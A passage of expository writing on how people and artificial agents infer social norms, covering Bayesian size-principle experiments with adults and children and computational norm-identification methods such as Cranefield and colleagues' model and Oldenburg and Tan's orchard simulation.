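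Partington and colleagues designed an experiment with 480 adults, first reported in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, in which the size principle and an automatic group bias predict different things. Participants saw an island of about 100 inhabitants. In one condition, 20 were Glerks and 80 were Hibbles, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon (7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles). A video then highlighted four Glerks with ribbons, each with the words "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule, including another Glerk, a Hibble, and a visitor from a third group, the Zorgs. In the other conditions, the rule-breakers' group made up 50%, 80% or all of the population.

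Both groups wore ribbons at the same rate in every condition, so a bias triggered by group behaviour should not vary. The size principle predicts that group size matters. If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, the chance of a random offender being a Glerk would be 7 in 35, and the chance of all four being Glerks would be about 1 in 625. Four offenders from a group that made up 80% of the island would be much less surprising. Participants could see the whole population, so the design also avoids the problem of how to count cases.

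As predicted, more adults thought the rule also bound the other group when the offenders came from an 80% majority (48%) than when they came from a 20% minority (28%). Among participants who stated a rule in their own words, 50% gave an inclusive rule in the 80% condition, compared with 30% in the 20% condition.

The size of the effect fits the model less well. Partington and colleagues compared the answers with a model that gave a parochial and an inclusive rule even prior odds. The last column of this table gives the prior odds that would make the model match each answer.

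| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Model's belief that the rule is inclusive | Participants who applied it to the other group | Prior odds on an inclusive rule needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | about 2 to 1 |

Participants gave inclusive answers more often than the model in every condition. Partington and colleagues conclude that people combine Bayesian inference with a prior that favours inclusive rules. But no single prior fits all four rows. Prior odds of 200 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule would come close to matching the answers in the 20% condition, but would predict 93% inclusive answers in the 50% condition, where participants gave 39%. People responded to group size, but much less sharply than the size principle predicts.

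Part of the mismatch may come from careless answers. In the 20% condition, 10% of participants said the rule did not apply even to another Glerk with a ribbon. If these participants were guessing, guesses would also account for about 10 of the 28 percentage points, but that still leaves far more inclusive answers than the model predicts. Participants may also have started with very different priors. If so, the share who gave an inclusive answer would not equal any one person's degree of belief.

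### How children's judgments change with age

Partington and colleagues ran a similar study over video calls with 120 children, 30 at each age from 5 to 8. They used only the 20% and 80% conditions. The table shows how often children of each age concluded that the rule applied only to the offenders' group, or to everyone, including the visitor. The remaining answers fell in between.

| Participants | Offenders' group | Binds only that group | Binds everyone |
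|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–6 | 20% of the island | 8% | 62% |
| Ages 5–6 | 80% of the island | 15% | 58% |
| Ages 7–8 | 20% of the island | 33% | 24% |
| Ages 7–8 | 80% of the island | 18% | 55% |
| Adults | 20% of the island | 54% | 24% |
| Adults | 80% of the island | 43% | 44% |

The younger children mostly thought that the rule applied to everyone, whichever group the offenders came from. The older children responded to group size, much as adults did. The statistical support for this age difference is modest. Across all the children, group size had no significant effect. Its effect grew significantly with age for judgments about the visitor ($p=0.046$), but the increase fell just short of significance for judgments about the other group ($p=0.075$). When Partington and colleagues then divided the children into two age groups, the age difference was clearer ($p=0.01$). They also excluded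 22% of the children's trials because the child did not apply the rule to another member of the offenders' own group.

The results count against the idea that young children automatically treat every norm as belonging to one group, since the youngest children tended to do the opposite. In *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), the same team argued that earlier studies should have compared children's answers with what the evidence supports, rather than with random guessing. Their meta-analysis of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 found that children's norm learning was appropriately sensitive to the evidence.

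Partington and colleagues caution that children may have different expectations about moral rules, since the rules in their study concerned ribbons and hats on imaginary creatures. In earlier work by others, children treated moral norms as binding on everyone but conventional norms as binding on a particular group.

### Where the examples come from

The derivation of the size principle assumed that examples are random draws from the cases that the true rule covers. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for dice, but parents react to the violations they notice rather than picking them at random from a complete list.

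Suppose the parent in the cat example wants the cat kept in and scolds every breach they notice. A child opening a door is easy to see, but a child failing to close one is not, so nine out of ten scoldings are for opening doors. Four scoldings for opening doors then have a probability of $0.9^4$, or 66%, under the consequence-based rule. They favour the act-based rule by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 under random sampling, so a child who began at even odds would be about 60% sure of it. If the parent never noticed omissions, the evidence would favour neither rule, however many scoldings the child heard.

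May's review reports that Nichols draws partly on recorded conversations to support the claim that children are mostly told what they themselves should or shouldn't do. Such recordings would look much the same whether parents held act-based rules or held broader rules and commented mainly on what they saw children do. A learner who treats the examples as random draws will become confident in the act-based rule in both cases, and will be wrong if the parents held broader rules.

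The same issue may help explain why the adults on the ribbon island were less decisive than the model. The experimenter chose which four offenders to show, so a participant who suspected that the video was simply about Glerks had little reason to treat the absence of Hibbles as evidence about the rule. The judgments about the visiting Zorg fit the view that most people did read something into that absence. In the 20% condition, 42% thought the rule applied to the Zorg, compared with 28% for the Hibble. The Zorg's absence from the video was uninformative because, unlike the ribbon-wearing Hibbles, it had not been there to be filmed.

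Deliberate teaching could strengthen the inference, because a good teacher chooses examples that show how far a rule extends. A teacher who wanted the rule to cover omissions would include one among the examples.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Even with ideal examples, the size principle cannot produce a sensible rule without help from the prior, because it always favours the narrowest rule that fits. If a child is scolded four times, the best-fitting rule is that the child must not do those four exact things on those four days. Citing Xu and Tenenbaum's work on word learning, Partington and colleagues acknowledge that a learner would never generalize if every logically possible hypothesis started out equally likely. Learners therefore need a prior that rules out absurdly specific rules. The two lines of research suggest that this prior must also favour different breadths for different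 parts of a rule, since people seem to expect rules to forbid a narrow range of things but apply to a broad range of people.

Learning a prior from experience still requires a hypothesis space. The participants who learned three consequence-based rules could expect a fourth only because they could already represent such rules. A defender of Mikhail could say that an innate moral grammar supplies this ability.

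In *Rational Rules* (2021), which extends the approach to moral learning as a whole, Nichols answers that the learning procedures are domain-general, since people use the same kind of inference to learn about words and dice. He still holds that people are built to follow rules of all sorts, and that representing a rule is enough to bring some motivation to follow it. Partington and colleagues give a similar answer for social scope, arguing that a learner who can tell Hibbles from Glerks already has what is needed to consider a rule that binds only Glerks.

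The same reply would work for the distinction between acts and outcomes. A child needs the ideas of causing something and letting it happen to understand everyday events, such as a drink spilling, and can reuse them to understand rules. If that is right, the size principle defeats the argument for innate knowledge that is specifically moral. Ideas of cause and intention could still be innate, and the experiments provide no evidence either way.

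Nichols's book uses this approach for several other parts of morality:

- **Double effect.** The harms that people cause intentionally are a subset of the harms that they foresee. May's example is making a classmate cry to create a diversion, as opposed to making a classmate cry by setting off the fire alarm. If children hear only about intended harms, the size principle favours a rule that covers only those.
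- **Liberty.** People assume that an act is allowed unless some rule forbids it. Mikhail treats this as part of the innate grammar. Nichols argues that children could learn it from the way adults teach rules.
- **Universal and relative rules.** A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month, then sees films in which it is a summer month, and concludes that the claim depends on where you are. Nichols thinks that people treat moral disagreement the same way. In experiments reported in *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people do use consensus to judge whether a moral claim is true for everyone.

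Lopez (2018), one of Nichols's co-authors on the 2016 paper, wrote that deciding between the learning account and the nativist one would take further investigation. She said the question matters because, if people learn these distinctions, moral judgment should be easier to change and improve than the nativist account suggests. May proposes testing the learning account by giving machine learning systems the evidence that children get. If the systems failed to learn the rules, that might count against Nichols's account, though the failure could also come from the systems' own priors.

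### When learners ask what a rule is for

The experiments used arbitrary rules, with no purpose for participants to discover. *Learning social rules* objects that moral rules are different because people can ask what they are for. Someone who knows a rule's purpose can spot loopholes and extend the rule to cases the examples didn't cover.

A child who learns that the cat must stay in because of the traffic outside has good reason to close a door that somebody else left open, even if the child has heard only about opening doors. The explanation raises the prior for the consequence-based rule, and could easily outweigh odds of 16 to 1 against it. Nichols's account can treat the explanation as further evidence, but the size principle then matters much less to the inference.

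May makes a related point about adults. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, in every age group and across many religious denominations. He doubts that better examples of what the rules covered caused this change. He thinks a larger factor was that people learned that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay, and found they could not keep both the affection and the rule.

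## Identifying norms from compliance and violation in agent societies

In the ribbon experiment, captions marked the islanders who were breaking the rule. Newcomers to a real community rarely get such labels and have to work out from people's behavior who is following the rules and who is breaking them. Computer scientists have studied this version of the problem for about 15 years under the name norm identification. They work on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs, called agents, act in a shared environment.

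The problem of identifying norms arises mostly in open systems, where agents built by different people can join and leave at any time. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015), a new agent cannot count on the operators to publish the norms, because the norms may be implicit, the agents may have no common vocabulary for describing them, and some agents may lie about them. An agent that guesses wrong risks a sanction, which can be a punishment or just a show of disapproval.

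Suppose a delivery robot is starting work in an office building. To get from the entrance to the office, robots pass through the corridor, the kitchen or the courtyard. The only norm is that robots must stay out of the kitchen, but nobody has told the new robot. It can watch other robots make the trip, and it can hear when one robot sounds its horn at another.

### Two earlier methods

Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues developed a method that identifies norms from sanctions. Their agent records what others do, and when it detects a sanction, it searches the record for an act or omission that tends to come before sanctions. They tested the method in simulations of a park where visitors litter and a restaurant where diners fail to tip. In the office building, the new robot would find that horns tend to follow trips through the kitchen.

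This method needs violations. If every robot stays out of the kitchen, no horn sounds, and the new robot cannot learn the ban. An agent therefore learns less this way in a community that follows its norms more closely.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2013, developed a method that learns from compliance. It assumes that the newcomer knows all the plans that the other agents could use. The newcomer then does the following:

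1. It watches a trip and works out the agent's goal and plan.
2. It generates every other plan that would have reached the same goal.
3. It lists everything the agent did as a possible obligation, and everything that appears only in the other plans as a possible prohibition.
4. After more trips, it deletes any obligation that an agent did not fulfil and any prohibition that an agent broke.

Suppose the first robot takes the corridor. The newcomer lists using the corridor as a possible obligation, and the kitchen and the courtyard as possibly off limits. When the second robot takes the courtyard, the newcomer deletes the corridor obligation and the courtyard ban. After two trips and no sanctions, only the kitchen ban remains, which is correct. But if a third robot cuts through the kitchen, the newcomer deletes the kitchen ban too, and no later evidence can restore it.

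Oren and Meneguzzi proposed a fix in which the newcomer counts the trips for and against each possible norm, and keeps the norm if the ratio is above a threshold. The right threshold is hard to choose, though. If there is no norm and robots use all three rooms equally often, two robots avoid each room for every one that enters it, so any threshold below 2 would make the newcomer think that all three rooms are off limits. With more rooms, the threshold would have to be higher.

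Both versions can also mistake other regularities for norms. Agents may avoid a route because it is slow, or take a step because they can't reach the goal without it. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge both problems. They tested only a simpler version of the method, in an unpublished simulation of drivers on a road network. That version found the norms when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when the newcomer had seen only a few trips.

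### Comparing each norm with no norm

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined the two kinds of evidence. The four authors include the developers of both earlier methods. They represent the environment as a graph in which each node is a state and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another. A plan is a path through the graph. Candidate norms take six forms:

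| Obligation | Matching prohibition |
|---|---|
| Visit node $n$ at some point | Never visit node $n$ |
| After reaching $m$, go to $n$ next | After reaching $m$, do not go to $n$ next |
| After reaching $m$, visit $n$ at some later point | After reaching $m$, never visit $n$ |

The hypothesis space contains every norm of these forms that the graph allows.

The candidate norms overlap, which makes it hard to give each one a probability. In a building with only two rooms, a ban on one would have the same effect as an obligation to use the other, so both could be true at once and their probabilities would not add up to 1. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each candidate as if it were the only norm and comparing it with the hypothesis that there are no norms. They use the odds form of Bayes' rule, which needs only the likelihoods of the two hypotheses.

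The first source of evidence is the route. The model assumes that an agent decides to comply with probability $c$, and then picks at random among the plans that respect the norm. Otherwise it ignores the norm and picks at random among all the plans. If $k$ plans reach the goal and $k_N$ of them respect norm $N$, the probability of a route $r$ is:

$$P(r\mid N)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c}{k_N}+\dfrac{1-c}{k} & \text{if } r \text{ respects } N\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-c}{k} & \text{if } r \text{ breaks } N\end{cases}$$

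If there are no norms, the probability is $1/k$. The formula includes the size principle, because a norm that permits fewer plans gives each permitted plan a higher probability. The observer can therefore learn from what agents avoid, without seeing a violation.

The second source of evidence is sanctions. The model uses three fixed rates: how often someone notices a violation, how often they then sanction it, and how often an agent gets a sanction for no normative reason. Cranefield and colleagues set these to 99%, 99% and 1%. At each step of a trip, the probabilities are:

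| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the norm | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The step does not break the norm | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The observer needs a lot of prior knowledge. It has to know the possible plans, each agent's starting point and destination, the rate of compliance and the three sanction rates. It also has to recognise a sanction before knowing any norms, though it does not need to know which norm the sanction was for. Cranefield and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people can tell that a stranger is shouting in anger without hearing the words.

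### Three trips through the building

To show how the update works in the office building, we use the sanction rates above, assume that robots comply 90% of the time, and start each candidate norm at odds of 0.5 relative to no norm, as Cranefield and colleagues did.

The first robot takes the corridor and no horn sounds. With no norms, the probability of this route is 1/3. Under the kitchen ban, two routes are permitted, so the probability is 0.9/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.48, which is 1.45 times as high. It is the same under the courtyard ban. An obligation to use the corridor permits only one route, so the probability is 0.93, or 2.8 times as high as with no norms. The absence of a horn does not help distinguish these hypotheses, since the robot broke none of the norms.

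The second robot goes through the courtyard, and again no horn sounds. The odds on the kitchen ban rise by another factor of 1.45. Under either of the other two candidates, this route has a probability of only 0.1/3, a tenth of its probability with no norms, and the violation would almost certainly have drawn a horn. Together, the route and the missing horn divide the odds on each of these candidates by about 500.

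The third robot goes through the kitchen, and a horn sounds as it enters. The route alone would divide the odds that the kitchen is banned by 10. But the horn is 98 times as likely if the ban exists, so overall the odds rise by a factor of 9.8.

| After each trip | Kitchen ban | Courtyard ban | Corridor obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corridor, no horn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
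| Courtyard, no horn | 1.05 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Kitchen, horn on entry | 10.3 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |

The third trip is the strongest evidence for the correct norm here, but it would have made Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method delete that norm. If the horn had not sounded, the odds on the kitchen ban would have fallen from 1.05 to 0.002. Tan and Ong's participants also believed more in a norm after an objection and less after silence, but their judgments moved much less. The large swings come from the assumption that agents sanction almost every violation.

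The new robot still has to decide which norms to follow. It could follow only those more likely than no norm, but the result would depend on the arbitrary starting odds. Cranefield and colleagues instead have the agent follow a fixed number of the top-ranked candidates, even if some are less likely than no norm. A robot that followed the top two here would avoid the courtyard unnecessarily.

Testing one norm at a time can also lead the new robot to infer a norm that nobody holds. If the building banned both the kitchen and the courtyard, compliant robots would always take the corridor, and an obligation to use the corridor would rank highest. The new robot would behave correctly on this trip, but it could take the corridor unnecessarily on a trip where the corridor is out of the way.

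### The evaluation

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method in a simulation on a random graph with 35 nodes and 1,932 candidate norms, seven of which were real. Each experiment had 50 runs, and the observer saw up to 100 trips in each run. Because different norms can have the same effect, they measured the observer's behaviour instead of checking whether it had named the right norms. Precision is the share of the plans the observer would carry out that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of the compliant plans that the observer would allow itself.

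Both measures rose quickly over the first 10 trips and slowly after that. Cranefield and colleagues then compared the method with the two earlier ones, using the threshold version of Oren and Meneguzzi's method (threshold 0.5). The table gives precision and recall, in percent, after 20 trips.

| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian | Savarimuthu and colleagues | Oren and Meneguzzi |
|---|---|---|---|
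| 1% | 65 and 96 | 45 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 30% | 67 and 85 | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 60% | 62 and 81 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 100% | 57 and 74 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the last row, agents pick their routes without regard to the norms, so only the sanctions provide evidence about the norms. Recall was still 74%.

The Bayesian method performs much better than the earlier methods, but the comparison does not show that they failed because their assumptions about compliance were wrong. Oren and Meneguzzi's method scored zero even when 99% of agents respected the norms, the condition it was designed for. The method based on sanctions did no better when violations were common. Cranefield and colleagues say that the earlier methods infer too many norms and rule out every permitted plan. They also acknowledge a possible mismatch, since the experiments used norms written in the Bayesian method's language.

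The graph may have made things worse because it was actually a tree, as Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) mention in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*. A tree has only one route between any two points unless an agent doubles back, so every step on the route is unavoidable, and Oren and Meneguzzi's method mistakes unavoidable steps for obligations. A tree also removes much of the Bayesian method's evidence from routes, because a compliant trip is equally likely with or without the norm when there is only one way to reach the goal. A graph with several routes to each goal would have tested both methods better.

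The Bayesian method's scores are also mixed. With 1% of agents ignoring the norms, recall rose from 43% after one trip to 96% after 20, but precision rose only from 63% to 65%. So the observer mostly learned which plans it had been wrong to avoid, and about a third of the plans it would carry out still broke a real norm. It was following 18 norms at the time, more than twice the real number. The comparison also has no agent that ignores the norms altogether, so it is unclear how much of the 65% came from learning.

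Cranefield and colleagues reported better results from earlier experiments in a 2015 abstract. An agent that followed the ten top-ranked norms behaved compliantly at least 70% of the time with many norms and up to 99% with few, when violations were rare.

The evidence on how much sanctions help is less clear. When 30% of trips ignored the norms, using sanctions raised precision but lowered recall, yet the 2016 paper concludes that sanctions substantially improved recall.

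### Real events and longer rules

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the method to real data in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*. GDELT is a database of world events that software extracts from news reports. From one year of its data, they built 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments and tested 1,640 candidate norms, such as an obligation for one country to respond to a certain kind of act by another. They counted an event as a sanction if one country disapproved of, rejected or reduced relations with another.

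Nobody has a list of the plans that governments choose between, so Murali and colleagues instead used a statistical model that predicts each event from the events before it. In this version, "no norm" means that the statistical model alone explains the sequence. They found that adding norms fitted the data significantly better. This is limited evidence that the inferred norms are real, because there is no list of true norms to check them against. A government might reliably respond to one act with another out of self-interest, and the model could classify this as an obligation.

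The 2016 method also needs a full list of candidate norms in advance, which excludes norms with conditions of unlimited length. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar, a set of instructions for building norms out of smaller parts. Each instruction has a probability, so the grammar also supplies the prior. This prior gives "no norm" a probability of one half and favours short, general norms over long, specific ones.

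The grammar can generate infinitely many norms, so the program cannot test them all and instead searches with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a random norm and repeatedly replaces a random part of it. It tends to keep changes that raise the prior times the likelihood, but sometimes accepts a worse norm so that it doesn't get stuck. On the 2016 graph, when 1% of agents ignored the norms, it had slightly higher precision than the original method but lower recall. When 30% ignored them, it was somewhat worse on both.

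Cranefield and Dhiman also tried it on a task that the original method could handle only with a smaller set of possible norms. A simulated robot arm moves coloured blocks between three zones. Under the hidden norm, whenever the arm had just put a red block in zone 1, its next block had to go in zone 2, although a square block could go in zone 3 instead. The true norm, or an equivalent one, was the most probable when up to 25% of the robots' runs ignored the norm. Above that, "no norm" was sometimes more probable than the true norm. The test used only one hidden norm and three trials at each level. The searches did not converge, so they could find a good norm but not give reliable probabilities for the alternatives.

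### Recent work

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, his 2026 doctoral thesis, Benoît Alcaraz reviews some 35 norm identification methods from the past 15 years. Among methods for agents that live alongside others, he distinguishes trial and error, communication, and observation. Trial and error is simple to build, but the agent breaks several norms before it learns them. Asking others is fairly safe but hard to implement well. Observation is also safe, though Alcaraz warns that it can miss prohibitions when everyone complies. The route evidence in Cranefield and colleagues' model partly addresses this problem, as long as agents could have taken other routes.

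Alcaraz suggests that Bayesian updating might help a single agent tell one individual's personal norm from a group norm, which he considers an open problem. The 2016 model would have trouble telling them apart. Suppose one robot in the office building dislikes traffic in the courtyard and sounds its horn at every robot that crosses it. Two crossings would raise the odds on a courtyard ban from 0.5 to nearly 50, because the model assumes that horns without a normative reason are rare and random. Cranefield and colleagues propose giving less weight to sanctions from agents who often punish trustworthy agents. Radkani and colleagues' participants made a similar adjustment when they had reason to doubt the authority's motives.

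Norms can also change. Alcaraz lists Bayesian updating among the ways to keep up, but the 2016 model would adapt much faster when a ban is lifted than when one is introduced. After 20 trips that avoid the kitchen, the odds on a kitchen ban are over 800. If the building then lifts the ban, two trips through the kitchen without a horn bring them below 0.01. Suppose instead that the new robot has seen ten trips through the courtyard without a horn, and the building then bans the courtyard. Each of those trips divided the odds on a courtyard ban by 500, but each sanctioned violation multiplies them by only 10, so it would take about 28 sanctioned violations before the ban looked more likely than no norm. Giving less weight to old evidence would help, but the model does not do this.

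The robots in these models start with a list or grammar of possible norms. *NormGym* tests language-model agents that start with neither. An agent has to work out one of 50 hidden norms, which include rules about queues and seats, and describe it in words. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best agent did this in 55.3% of test episodes.

The evidence in *NormGym* is much cleaner than in Cranefield and colleagues' simulation. Every violation immediately gets a visible red mark, and every learning period includes at least one other agent who breaks the norm. If a move goes unmarked, the norm must therefore allow it. A Bayesian learner with the 50 norms as its hypothesis space could rule out every candidate that forbids the move. The language models rarely made such inferences, and training them helped little.

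## A newcomer learns the rules of a Markov game

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, by Oldenburg and Tan, a newcomer joins a small farming community in a simulated world and watches it for 300 time steps. The robot in the office building could hear a horn when another robot broke a norm, but this newcomer never sees one member punish or praise another. Its only evidence of the community's norms is what the members do, and especially what they pass up.

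### An orchard and a river

The community is modeled as a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state $s$, and each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $R_i$ gives agent $i$'s reward for that step. Agents try to collect as much reward as they can. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fraction $\gamma$.

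Oldenburg and Tan built their environment from parts of Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind. Agents move around a grid and eat apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and every action carries a penalty of 0.01. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so an orchard that has been stripped may stay bare. Dirt builds up in a river, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Any agent can clean it, but cleaning takes time and gives the cleaner no direct reward. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory, but neighbours can still walk in and take the apples. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

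Nothing in this world's physics involves norms. A norm-augmented Markov game adds them as follows:

- There is a set of possible norms.
- Each agent has a prior belief about which of these norms everybody follows, allowing for a small rate of violations.
- Each agent has a cost $C_i(\nu)$ for breaking norm $\nu$. It works like a bad conscience, since nobody else imposes it.

An agent then tries to maximise its ordinary reward minus the cost it expects from breaking norms:

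$$R'_i = R_i-\sum_{N}P_i(N\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in N}C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $N$ is a set of norms, and $P_i(N\mid h)$ is the probability the agent assigns, after the history $h$, to $N$ being the set in force. $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the agent's behaviour breaks norm $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. If an agent is 60% sure that taking apples is banned, and the penalty for breaking the ban is 1, it expects to lose 0.6 by taking an apple, so an apple worth 1 would still be worth taking.

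### Rules with conditions and deadlines

Oldenburg and Tan write norms in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, such as "this cell holds an apple."

A prohibition consists of a kind of action and a result that the action must not have. In one example, the action is moving into a cell, and the banned result is being in a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An agent breaks this rule as soon as it makes such a move.

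An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. In one example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. A cleaner that goes off to eat apples violates the norm only if the 20 steps run out before it has cleaned the river.

Prohibitions and obligations are interchangeable in principle, because negating the result turns one into the other. Oldenburg and Tan kept both because it seemed more natural to write "don't empty the orchard" as a prohibition and "pay the cleaner" as an obligation.

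To make the hypothesis space, they combined the available conditions and numerical thresholds and kept the rules that were neither impossible nor trivial. This gave 68 candidates:

| Candidate norm | Number |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is dirtier than some threshold (30% to 60%) | 7 |
| Don't move while facing north, east, south or west | 4 |
| Don't enter a cell that holds an apple, or is not yours, or both | 3 |
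| Don't enter a cell with an apple that has too few others around it (some versions cover only other agents' land) | 17 |
| Clean the river when it is dirtier than some threshold, if you have a certain role | 21 |
| Pay someone if you haven't paid anyone for 10 to 30 steps, if you have a certain role | 15 |
| Sanction any agent that breaks a norm | 1 |

Some of these are absurd, such as the ban on moving while facing east. Others are close variants of each other, which causes trouble later.

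### How an agent plans around norms

To choose an action, an agent estimates its Q-value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The fraction $\gamma$ is 0.9, so ten extra steps cut the value of an apple to about a third. The agents estimate Q-values by simulating possible futures up to 20 steps ahead, a method called real-time dynamic programming.

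Obligations make planning harder because they stretch over many steps, so the agents switch between two simpler problems. In reward-oriented planning, an agent collects apples, takes into account the penalty for any prohibition it would break, and ignores obligations. When an obligation's trigger comes true, the agent switches to obligation-oriented planning. It then gets a reward of 1 for reaching the obligation's goal and none for apples, and it still incurs penalties for its actions and for any prohibition it breaks. If several obligations are pending, the agent handles them in the order they arose.

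With this shortcut, a farmer collecting apples doesn't plan for an upcoming payment, so it may be on the far side of the map from the cleaner when the payment is due.

A newcomer is also unsure which norms are in force, and it can't average over every possible set of them. Instead, it complies with a norm once its belief that the norm is in force reaches 0.95, and ignores the norm until then. Oldenburg and Tan also describe agents that pick norms to follow at random, in proportion to their belief in each one. Picking at random matters more when a whole community is still learning.

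### From behaviour to belief

The newcomer sees the full state of the world and every action the others take. If $a$ stands for the actions that the others have just taken, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior for a set of norms $N$:

$$P(N\mid h,a)=\frac{P(a\mid h,N)\,P(N\mid h)}{P(a\mid h)}$$

The likelihood $P(a\mid h,N)$ is the hard part because the others might also be unsure of the norms. To predict their behaviour, the newcomer would then need to know what each of them believes, and each might be reasoning about everyone else's beliefs in turn.

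Oldenburg and Tan avoid this with the shared-norm assumption. The newcomer assumes that the others all plan in the way described above and know the same norms with certainty. It can then infer the norms directly, without modeling each agent's beliefs about them, and pool the evidence from all the agents. Oldenburg and Tan admit that the assumption may be false. If the others are still learning too, the newcomer will treat their mistakes as evidence about the norms.

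The assumption leaves a second problem. Any combination of the 68 candidates could be in force, and there are $2^{68}$ combinations, or about 300 billion billion. The newcomer can't keep track of a belief in each one, so it uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the probability of a set of norms as the product of separate beliefs in its members. It updates each belief on its own:

$$\tilde P(\nu\mid h,a)\propto P(a\mid h,\nu)\,\tilde P(\nu\mid h)$$

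Here $P(a\mid h,\nu)$ is the probability of the others' actions if $\nu$ were the only norm in force. That leaves 68 numbers to update. Cranefield and colleagues similarly compared each norm with no norms at all. But the newcomer in the orchard follows every norm that passes the cutoff, rather than a fixed number of top-ranked norms.

The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann choice rule with $\beta$ set to 1. Each option's value is the Q-value an agent would calculate if it knew norm $\nu$. Breaking the norm lowers an action's Q-value, so the norm makes compliance more likely. The newcomer can learn about an obligation before its deadline, because a cleaner who heads for a dirty river is already doing what the obligation would lead it to do.

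To calculate other agents' Q-values, the newcomer has to know what they want. In the orchard everyone gets the same reward from an apple, so if an agent passes one up, a norm is a good explanation. Tan and Ong's participants had a harder problem, because they also had to infer what the actor and the judge wanted. A newcomer to a community with varied tastes would face the same problem, and if it was wrong about those tastes, it would mistake some of them for norms.

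### How many observations it takes

The newcomer initially gives each candidate norm a probability of 0.05, so it expects three or four norms to be in force. It complies with a norm once that probability reaches 0.95. The odds must therefore rise from $1/19$ to $19$, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of $19\times19=361$.

A simplified example gives a sense of how much watching that requires. Suppose an agent faces a single choice between a move that may be forbidden, worth $r$, and an alternative worth nothing. Breaking the norm costs 1, and nothing that happens later matters. Under the Boltzmann rule, the agent avoids the move with probability $1/(1+e^{r})$ if there is no norm and $1/(1+e^{r-1})$ if there is. Each time an agent avoids the move, the odds on the norm rise by a factor of:

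$$\frac{1+e^{r}}{1+e^{r-1}}$$

| Value of the move | Chance of avoiding it without the norm | Chance of avoiding it under the norm | Factor for each avoidance | Avoidances needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1.46 | 16 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 1.86 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 2.51 | 7 |

The newcomer learns more when an agent resists a temptation than when it avoids something it had no reason to do. A violation, however, is weaker evidence against a norm when the agent gains from it, because someone might knowingly break a norm for a reward. A forbidden move worth nothing multiplies the odds on the norm by 0.54, while one worth 1 multiplies them by 0.68.

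The factor for an avoidance cannot exceed $e$, about 2.7, because the violation cost is 1, so the newcomer needs at least six avoidances. If the newcomer assumed a much higher violation cost to others, five avoidances of a move worth 1 would be enough.

The counts in the table assume that nobody breaks the norm while the newcomer is watching. If the others broke it as often as the Boltzmann rule predicts, the newcomer would need about 50 observations on average, whether the move was worth 0 or 1. The experienced agents in the simulation pick the action with the highest Q-value, but the newcomer assumes that they often do not, so their consistency gives it stronger evidence than a noisier community would.

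In the full model, Q-values depend on an agent's possible actions over the next 20 steps, so the number of observations needed to learn a rule varies by location. For example, an apple right next to an agent tempts it far more than a distant one, which has little effect.

### What the newcomer learned

In the passive-learning experiment, three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian) followed a set of norms with complete certainty. The newcomer was a second egalitarian. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times, with 300 steps per run.

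The full set had two prohibitions and three obligations. The prohibitions protected apples on other agents' land and apples with too few other apples around them. The obligations included the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples.

The newcomer counts as having acquired a norm when its belief in that norm reaches 0.95. Recall is the share of the community's norms that the newcomer acquired. Precision is the share of its acquired norms that the community followed. The last two columns of this table are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

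| Step | Recall | Precision | True norms acquired | False norms acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4 | 9 |

By the end, the newcomer had learned about four of the five norms, along with about nine that nobody in the community was following. More evidence did not correct these errors, and in the second half of the run the newcomer acquired about one more true norm and about five more false ones.

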